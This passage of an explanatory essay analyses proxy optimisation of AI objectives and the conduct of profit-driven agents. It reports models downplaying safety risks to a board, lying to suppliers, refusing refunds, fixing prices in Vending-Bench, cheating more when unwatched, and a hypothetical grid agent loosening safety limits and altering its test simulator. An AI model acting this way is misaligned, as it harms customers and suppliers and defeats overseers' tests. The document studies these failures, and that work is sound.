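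Using several proxies helps if their errors differ. With four noisy scores whose errors are independent, an option with an average score of 4 is worth 3.2, compared with 2 if it had only a single score of 4. Using the lowest score works better against exploits. If two scorers had independent one-in-a-thousand exploits, only one option in a million would exploit both, and the top-scoring option of 10,000 would be worth about 3.8 instead of −1. A second scorer with the same exploits as the first would add nothing. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles (groups of reward models) reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Independence may also be a poor assumption when an agent can deliberately search for options that exploit every scorer.

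## When leaving values out of the objective does harm

Optimising a proxy can lower the true value even if the proxy perfectly measures everything it includes. Suppose a mill owner tells an AI system to make as much cloth as possible, and the system counts every metre correctly. The objective omits the workers' rest and the state of the river, so the system scores higher by sacrificing both for slightly more cloth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this kind of omission and proved that, in their model, maximisation drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

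### What happens to unmentioned features

In the model, a state of the world is a list of features that people care about, such as rest, clean water and cloth. Each feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. Raising any feature increases the true value of the state but uses limited resources. The AI system receives an objective that rises with some of the features and leaves out the others. It then changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as resources allow.

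Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the objective is revenue plus engagement.

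For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below 0. The true value is the sum of all four, which is 16, but the objective counts only revenue and engagement. As the system moves resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, with all four features at 5. But the objective can still rise from 10 to about 14.1, so the system continues until diversity and well-being reach 0. The true value is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

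To prove that unmentioned features end at their floors, suppose the objective is at its maximum but some unmentioned feature is still above its floor.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The objective stays the same and the cost falls.
2. Spend the savings on a small increase in a mentioned feature.
3. The objective is now higher than its supposed maximum, which is a contradiction.

This argument doesn't depend on how the system searches or on any hostility towards people. It also doesn't show how long the process takes. Its strongest assumption is in the first step, that lowering an unmentioned feature always frees resources. But if exhausted weavers make less cloth, the system has a reason to let them rest, though only while rest increases output.

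### When the result is worse than today

An outcome with every unmentioned feature at its minimum is not necessarily bad. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when it is, using an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64.

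Now suppose the objective is x alone. The table shows a system that starts with both features at 3 and reduces y only when that is necessary to increase x.

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The system first uses spare resources, which helps. Later it gives up more and more beauty for less and less happiness, and the value ends at 4.25. But if happiness and beauty both start at 2, the same process raises the value from 4 to 4.25.

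Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to identify the dangerous cases. It requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or worse than the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete objective can push the true value below any level, provided the floor of an unmentioned feature is low enough. In Neth's example, a floor of −100 for beauty would let the value fall to about −96.

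Neth objects that Compactness is too weak, because actual floors may not be that low. The example satisfies Compactness, but a system that starts with both features at 2 improves the world, because the floor at 0 stops it from doing more damage.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true value with a lower limit. If value can never fall below zero, every feasible state is worth at least zero, and without floors the set of feasible states is unbounded, which violates Compactness. But converting x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 would not change which states are better, so maximising x would do the same damage as before even though Compactness would no longer hold.

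Neth suggests two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires every best state to have at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. A system that maximises the objective then always misses the best state. Neth compares the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where the best agreement would probably not leave every absent party with nothing. The condition can fail, for example when the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the true value is x + 2y, because maximising y alone also maximises the true value.

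An outcome can fall short of the best state and still improve on today's, so Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some feature left out of the objective is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the objective then ends in proxy failure. The example meets this condition when both features start at 3, but not when they start at 2.

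Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the earlier proof already shows that the feature falls to its minimum. It is useful in practice for checking each omitted feature, by asking whether people would prefer today's world to one where that feature was as low as possible and everything else was as good as resources allowed. They surely would if the feature were clean drinking water, and probably wouldn't if it were the variety of office furniture. People can answer without quantifying value, because they only need to judge which state is better.

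Numerical values also make it possible to calculate two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 when both features start at 3, and −0.25, a small gain, when they start at 2.

Neth uses ideal loss to decide whether finding and maximising the true value is worth the effort. If the effort reduces value by 1, it is still better than maximising the proxy, which has an ideal loss of 2.4. But if both features start at 3, doing nothing is better than either, because the best state is only 0.64 better than the present one, less than the 1 lost in reaching it.

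### Wrong weights and missing prices

An objective can mention every feature and still do harm if it weighs them badly. Neth's example could also describe 20 units of food shared between two people, where each doubling of a person's food adds 1 to their well-being. The best division is 10 units each, but maximising the first person's well-being alone gives that person 19 units and leaves the other with 1, the minimum.

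Suppose the objective includes both people but gives the first twice the weight of the second. The first person then gets 13.3 units and the second gets 6.7, and total well-being is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If the first person has four times the weight, the total falls to 6. At 19 times the weight or more, the second person gets the minimum, as if the objective had left them out.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. For any feasible state in which no feature can rise without another falling, however little people like that state, some objective that rises with every feature has its maximum there. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it might still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.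 The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. In the food example, moderate errors in the weights did little harm.

Both problems apply to prices. An objective based on prices leaves out anything without a price. An externality, such as a factory's smoke, already does harm at ordinary levels of production. In the model, a system that maximises priced output will also keep pushing unpriced things down to their minimum levels, unless they help produce something with a price. On a farm run this way, bees that pollinate the crops might survive, but wild orchids in the same field would not.

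Things with prices can still get the wrong weights, because prices reflect rich people's preferences more strongly. If the first person in the food example is 19 times as rich as the second, they can buy 19 of the 20 units, and a system that follows prices will leave that division in place. The ideal proxy loss is about 2.4, but the actual loss is zero because the system changes nothing. Missing prices are more dangerous because they can lead a system to make the world worse than it already is.

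### Strong pay for measured work

Incentive pay can lead people to neglect whatever it doesn't reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and concentrate on the basic skills the tests covered.

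Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. Suppose a builder is renovating a house and is content to work a certain number of hours without extra pay. The owner can easily see whether the work finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless.

- With a bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail. The builder spends no time on detail, and the job is worthless.
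- With a penalty for finishing on time, the builder neglects the schedule.
- With a fixed payment, the builder has no financial reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the hours as the owner asks.

The result holds only if the tasks compete for the builder's time. If work on one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task does less harm and may help both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives for measured tasks when important competing tasks are hard to measure. Employers can also limit competing activities, for example by restricting personal business during working hours. They can put easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. Or they can let the worker own the asset that might otherwise lose value. In American fast-food chains, franchisees owned the returns from their restaurants and paid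 at most 10% of sales to the chain, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

Some of this advice applies to AI better than the rest. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, or let one agent optimise a measurable task while people judge another agent's work on tasks that are harder to measure. Separating the tasks helps only if the first agent can't take resources from the second. A flat reward is harder to copy, because the argument for it depends mostly on the builder's willingness to do decent work for a fixed payment. A system that learns only from its reward would learn nothing from a constant one. A language model that already follows instructions is more like the builder, so the nearest equivalent to a fixed payment may be to optimise such a model only weakly.

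### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers might avoid harmful omissions by describing what they want in enough detail. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how much detail this would take for what they call consequentialist objectives. These objectives, such as profit, score outcomes and ignore how the agent brings them about.

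The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. Contemporary value is the best expected value an agent can achieve when its way of acting is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. Primordial value is the expected result when a highly capable agent that understands the environment maximises the best objective that contains no information about what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these two values.

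One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid. Its objective rewards reducing outages and passing a periodic simulation test. Most outages occur because sensors trigger protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensors' safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. This takes considerable skill, whereas random changes to the code would probably never get past review.

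Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the information about people's true preferences that a safe objective must contain, measured in bits:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here each outcome has a chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

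The factor 1/p arises because designers write the objective before they know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective has to identify about a million safe outcomes correctly for the agent to find one it can reach.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a second probability of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, which is half a megabyte, or 4 million answers to yes-or-no questions. Collecting that many answers from human raters would be difficult but possible.

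Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of what the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But an objective only has to pick out some safe outcome, and the information needed for that depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough. It would take a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe.

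Safe outcomes could be that rare among all possible records, most of which would be meaningless noise. But the theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. Human preferences have much more structure. A rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied with power" excludes a huge number of outcomes at once.

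A second theorem allows for some structure by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are all equally good. The factor 1/p then depends on the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces the information required, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. If one group contained every future in which people are safe and the grid works, a capable agent could almost always reach some member of it, so 1/p would be close to 1 and the theorem would require very little information.

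The main theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, since people evolved in this world and have learned to want many things it can supply. The theorem also covers only objectives that designers fix in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it applies to a system that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, because such a system may not maximise any objective. So the theorem describes a real difficulty, but the claim that the necessary information is unobtainable depends on assumptions that may well be false.

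Their third result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. When designers can supply only a little information about their preferences, some combination of objective and optimisation pressure does better than contemporary value, as long as some of the ways of acting that look equally promising without that information turn out better than others. The proof limits the agent with a KL penalty like those developers already use. It doesn't show how large the improvement is or how to find the right level of pressure.

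*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces the earlier reference points. The upper one is now baseline value, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one is orthogonal value, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want. The severity of a failure depends on how far it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below baseline. The new upper reference point is easier to interpret because measuring against it directly compares deploying the agent with not deploying it, as Neth's actual proxy loss does.

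### Learning what people want

Instead of writing an objective, designers could have the system learn people's preferences. In decision theory, anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some utility function, even if nobody can write it down. Neth argues that consistency is not enough for an AI system, which could be perfectly consistent and still kill everyone. Under suitable assumptions, learning someone's preferences is also equivalent to learning their utility function, so it is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

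Neth seems right that the two tasks have the same target, but learning can still be easier in practice because people often recognise a bad result they would never have thought to exclude in advance. However, their choices are ambiguous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. If health is her reason, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that thought she enjoyed vegetables would cook more of them.

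The paper shows that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. Suppose a day of training is worth −1 point to a runner and leads to a race worth 100 points the next day, after which the runner can't train again for about 100 days. Training and then racing earns almost 1 point a day on average. If a learned objective mistakenly awards 5 points for each day of training, an agent can score 5 points a day by making the runner train forever and never race, while the runner loses 1 point a day.

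A standard method of learning rewards from choices makes this mistake when people choose partly for later benefits. The damage is this severe only when the real reward is hard to obtain often and the unpleasant step towards it is easy to repeat.

A learned objective may also contain a rare exploit like those described earlier. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent that controls two railway switches scores three of the four possible settings as people would, but gives its highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash.

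### Changing the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how designers could reach the best state by regularly revising the objective. They define a feature's sensitivity as the value gained from spending slightly more resources on it. In Neth's example, when happiness is at 4 and beauty at 2, beauty is four times as sensitive. Optimizing only for beauty would increase overall value until happiness and beauty were equal, and the designers would then have to change the objective or stop.

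With more features, the objective should include the most and least sensitive ones and hold the others constant. Resources then move to where they do the most good, and repeated revisions lead to the best state. This assumes that people can revise the objective before the system has moved too far.

Holding constant the features left out of the objective can help even without revisions. If both features in Neth's example start at 3 and the system must keep beauty at 3, happiness rises to 3.58 and the true value rises from 6 to 6.58, which is close to the maximum. If both start at 2 and beauty is again held constant, the true value rises from 4 to 6.

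Neth objects that designers use a proxy because they lack the knowledge these methods require. To choose the right features, they would have to measure every feature at some point, along with its effect on the true value. To hold the others constant, they would have to know what those features are and whether any had changed. Using several proxies has a similar weakness, because all of them may omit the same hard-to-measure feature.

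Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider revising the objective without holding anything constant. In the worst case, the system destroys a large amount of an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. They avoid this by assuming that the system never wastes resources. It may reduce diversity on the website, but only to earn more revenue.

Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest updating the objective while the agent works. People could comment on what the agent does, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Designers would then have to supply less information at the start, though Marklund and colleagues leave open when this approach would prevent catastrophe.

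### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most modest remedy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when the true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. People could do this without measuring each feature, because they would only need to know whether things were improving. If both features in the example start at 3, people would stop the system at a value of 6.58.

People would have to notice quickly, because the losses accelerate. Raising happiness from 3.58 to 4 lowers the true value by about 0.6, and the remaining quarter of a point lowers it by another 1.75. Some effects also take years to appear. Even when people see things getting worse, they may not know whether the system is responsible. A river might lose its fish because of the mill or a drought, and good rainfall might hide the mill's damage for a while.

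The system must also let people switch it off, and an institution may have legal or political reasons to keep it running. Still, Neth thinks it is probably easier to build AI systems that let people switch them off than to construct the best proxy for every situation.

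## Profit as an objective and whether markets correct it

Companies that use AI agents usually want them to make money, and profit is easy to measure. But profit is calculated from prices, so it omits any harms and benefits that prices don't reflect. It also counts a dollar from a deceived customer the same as a dollar from a satisfied one. Human managers pursue profit too, but law, reputation and conscience restrain most of them. Researchers have tested how AI agents behave when given the same goal, and economists have begun to model whether markets would restrain them.

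### One added paragraph

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models in the role of financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products with $85 million in annual revenue. The assistant reported to the finance chief and the board. In each trial, the model read one of three documents, rated the severity of any problem and decided whether to recommend informing the board.

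- Workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator noted that the threshold for telling the board was five.
- Seven of 12 near misses had happened on the third shift, which worked only a fifth of the hours. The plant's safety manager credited that shift's habit of reporting them.
- A cleaner's average eye-irritation score was exactly at a legal boundary, but its median score was below it. The regulatory manager relied on the median and chose the milder label.

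In a third of the trials, the model received only its role and the company's policies. In another third, it also received a paragraph stating that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss material risks. The last third used a longer version of this paragraph that listed the costs of both mistakes. Neither version included an instruction to play down a risk. With 50 repetitions of each combination, there were 3,600 trials.

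A panel of three models, one of which was also among the eight tested, judged whether each answer simply accepted the employee's reassurance. The short paragraph raised the share of such answers by 6.8 percentage points, and the longer one by 5.4. Recommendations to inform the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5% with the short paragraph and to 66.0% with the longer one. The models also rated the same facts as less severe.

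The models acknowledged the risks in over 99% of trials with or without the paragraph, but their reasoning about money differed. Without the paragraph, 56% of the reasoning records used profitability as a reason to escalate, for instance because liability would cost more than an investigation. With the short paragraph, 46% did, and the share that used profitability to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. A careful profit maximiser might well have informed the board, so the models seem to have followed a crude idea of profit rather than a good estimate of it.

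Risk-dismissing answers rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned at greater length. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the average shift of 6.8 points may be a poor guide to current ones. The direction of the shift looks more reliable than its size, because in a further 1,800 trials with four models, risk-dismissing answers rose by between 5.8 and 20 points in all five industries tested.

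### What the wording controls show

The added paragraph combined a profit goal with a warning against needless escalation, and the warning alone might have caused the shift. To separate the two effects, So removed the warning and gave four models different goals, with 360 trials per goal.

| Stated goal | Change in risk-dismissing answers, in points |
|---|---|
| Growth | +9.7 |
| Efficiency | +9.7 |
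| Profit | +8.3 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Alignment with stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety | +0.6 |

A profit goal alone was enough to cause the shift, and adding safety to the goal did not clearly reduce it. The safety result suggests that simply having a goal in the prompt does not cause the shift.

The paper concludes that the effect depends on the direction of the goal, and it counts every goal except safety as serving profit. That grouping is debatable, because "reasonable diligence" asks for care, yet its effect was close to that of profit. Perhaps the models take any ordinary business language as a cue that minor worries can wait. The experiment is also too small to rank the goals above the last row, so it gives little support to the paper's further prediction that more forceful wording has a stronger effect.

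The profit goal made the models less likely to inform the board of safety trends that might foreshadow a serious incident, even though company policy told them to do so and the prompt described missing a material risk as a mistake. This is a reason to doubt that the models were simply doing what they were told. The safety goal's failure to shift their judgments is weaker evidence, because models that were already as cautious as they thought safety required would also have shown no change.

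### A shop scored on its bank balance

An agent that runs a business for months has many more chances to make money by being dishonest. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month and told it to make a profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the result as close to success, with some curious failures. Anthropic's partner in the project, the testing company Andon Labs, also runs simulated shops.

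In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Under its instructions, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

Sales in the simulated shop depend on factors such as price, season and weather. If they do not also depend on how the shop has treated earlier customers, every refund simply reduces profit. A real shop that refused refunds might lose regular customers. As in the previous section's examples, the agent has no reason to protect something its objective omits unless doing so also raises its score.

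Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut. At the end of the year, the model listed unpaid refunds among its successful strategies.

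Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. The model then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00. That supplier matched the invented price, which raised the model's bank balance just as honest bargaining would have.

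### Price-fixing between agents

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. They can therefore agree on prices openly, which would usually be illegal for real competitors. Earlier experiments found that language models could keep output low and prices high even when they saw only past results.

Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in a vending-machine game in July 2026. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), all three bought drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then dropped its price to $2.14, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a fine or disqualification. Management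 gave every complaint the same noncommittal answer and never intervened.

Members of a cartel can profit by cheating. Suppose the three machines all charge $2.15 and split sales of 90 bottles a day equally. Each makes 65 cents a bottle on 30 bottles, or $19.50 a day. A seller that charges a cent less and takes every sale makes 64 cents a bottle on 90 bottles, or $57.60. But when a seller did this in the July game, customers saved only a cent a bottle. Cartel members can also punish cheats. Claude Opus 4.8 threatened rivals with a price war if they did not return to the agreed price, and after one agreement it raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

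Models differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices across five arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but kept lying to suppliers.

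### Whether misconduct pays

Andon Labs lists an average balance of $11,181.87 for Opus 5 in its single-player test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes this figure, rounded to $11,182, to the competitive test, but TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished the July arena game with about $7,000. Price-fixing cannot explain the larger figure, because an agent playing alone has no rivals to collude with.

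The table compares single-player balances with conduct in both versions of the test.

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every arena game |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived others and formed cartels |
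| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about refunds and formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refused collusion |

The most profitable model was also one of the most honest, so success in this test does not require lying. GPT-5.5 earned less alone, but Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it beat Opus 4.7 in competition using clean tactics. But another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, set up and betrayed the July cartel, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

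Opus 4.8 is the main example of better conduct with lower earnings. Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels. It earned much less than Opus 4.7, probably more because of bad business decisions than because of honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also paid about twice the prices that Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left its vending machine mostly empty. Some of Opus 4.7's better prices may have come from lies, but honesty doesn't explain the empty machine. Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still earned less than Opus 4.7.

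One could estimate how much money honesty costs a model by running it with and without an instruction to deal honestly and comparing the balances. Comparing different models cannot show this, because they also differ in skill.

### Whether agents treat the test as a game

If an agent believes that its customers are simulated, refusing a refund may tell us little about how it would treat a real person. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But it also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", though later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it, and it would have had no obvious reason to refuse if it had regarded the whole exercise as a game.

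Detecting a test can also make an agent more careful. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Good conduct that depends on the risk of punishment may disappear in a real business where nobody is checking.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often models cheated on a task that tempted them to. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as tentative, and the task was not a business simulation.

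An agent's suspicion can also affect its earnings. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Fable 5.2 recalled reading the paper behind Vending-Bench and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. The model placed small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth. Such an agent's low score is a poor measure of its business ability.

Nobody yet knows which way these effects go overall. In Anthropic's own audits, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for not reporting whether those choices were better or worse. Real businesses would provide stronger evidence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start businesses and compete for actual profit, but the shops on display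 have made few sales. One shop, which sells funeral programmes, has made two sales and lost $503, so it has had little opportunity to mistreat anyone.

### How wages and prices restrain an agent

Real markets would punish some of the conduct seen in Vending-Bench. Customers can leave a shop that refuses refunds if they find out and have somewhere else to go. But a supplier who matched a false quote may never learn that it was false. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a form of discipline that doesn't depend on anyone noticing misconduct.

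In this model, the agent instead misbehaves by neglecting its owner's profit in favor of something else it values, such as passing performance tests without solving the underlying problems. The model has four steps.

1. Each firm has AI capacity A. Its agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to raising a proxy score that is worth nothing to the owner.
2. The owner hires workers, L, at the going wage. Output is z × L^ℓ × a^γ, where z is productivity, so useful AI work and labour make each other more productive.
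3. With probability q, a disaster strikes all firms and destroys part of their output. The more capacity agents divert in total, the higher q is.
4. The agent chooses b to maximise m × profit + f(b). Here m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk of disaster, and f(b) is the proxy score, which rises more and more slowly as b grows.

The agent keeps diverting capacity until diverting one more unit would lower its expected profit by as much as it would raise the proxy score.

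Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour and 0.3 for AI, and every agent halves its useful work. Firms want fewer workers, but the number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls by 19%. Output also falls by 19%. With cheaper labour, an extra unit of useful AI work becomes about 62% more profitable than before, compared with 19% if the wage had stayed the same. An agent therefore gives up more profit with each further unit of work it diverts, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

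This restraint has limits. An agent that gives no weight to profit will ignore the change, and one that gives it some weight may still divert a lot of capacity. Because the restraint works by lowering wages, workers bear part of the cost of the agents' misbehaviour. It also does nothing about an agent that cares only about profit, which diverts no capacity in this model but could still lie to suppliers and fix prices, as the Vending-Bench agents did.

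### Shared risk and two equilibria

The risk of a common disaster weakens price discipline. As agents divert more, the disaster becomes more likely, and each agent's expected reward from useful work falls. Pinter assumes that the proxy score is unaffected, because an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if its firm loses its income tomorrow. So when some agents divert more, the others have more reason to do the same.

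An invented example shows how this can lead to two outcomes. Each firm has a capacity of 1, the exponent on AI work is 0.3, the proxy score is 0.458 × ln(1 + b/0.2), and the disaster destroys all output. The last two columns show the value to an agent of putting slightly more capacity into each use, scaled so that useful work is worth 1 when nobody diverts any capacity and there is no risk.

| Share diverted by all agents | Chance of disaster | Value of more useful work | Value of more diversion |
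|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.07 | 1.53 |
| 20% | 2% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 20% | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.51 |

At 10% diversion, diverting is worth more than useful work, so agents divert more until they reach 20%. At 40%, useful work is worth more, and they move back towards 20%. At 50%, a disaster is so likely that useful work is much less attractive, so agents divert still more and settle at about 60%. The economy can stay at either 20% or 60%, depending on how much risk the agents expect. People's expected consumption is about 92% of what it would be with no diversion and no risk if the economy stays at 20%, and about 23% if it stays at 60%.

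Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if the chance of disaster is fixed. In the example, agents would divert about 19% if there were no chance of disaster. The second equilibrium also depends on the assumption about the proxy score. If a disaster reduced the score by the same proportion as profit, m would multiply both sides of the agent's choice and cancel out, and agents would no longer divert more because of the risk. A developer could try to arrange this by withholding credit for a task until its consequences were known, although some consequences take years to appear.

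### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Firms in the basic model can also buy too much AI capacity, because each is too small to affect wages or the overall risk of disaster and so ignores three effects of all firms expanding. First, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and weakens price discipline. Second, the extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which harms everyone directly. Third, the higher risk encourages still more diversion. Under certain conditions, people would be better off if all firms cut capacity slightly.

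With two industries, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices, and final goods need both. More AI capacity in the device industry increases both output and diversion there. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the software agents return to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, their diversion falls by more than the device agents' diversion rises, and people benefit from the expansion. A small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry but does harm in the other. The reversal disappears if devices can easily replace software. Regulators would therefore need to know how the industries depend on each other before setting such a charge.

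More verification is not always better either. If all firms spend more on verifying their agents' work, the agents do more useful work and wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and partly undoes the improvement. But shifting a small amount of money from new capacity to verification can reduce both diversion and risk without reducing useful output. Putting many firms' agents under one controller could help or hurt, because the controller would weigh the benefit of lower wages from diversion against the added risk to all its firms.

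Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion, and the shared risk added little to it. Their pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses.

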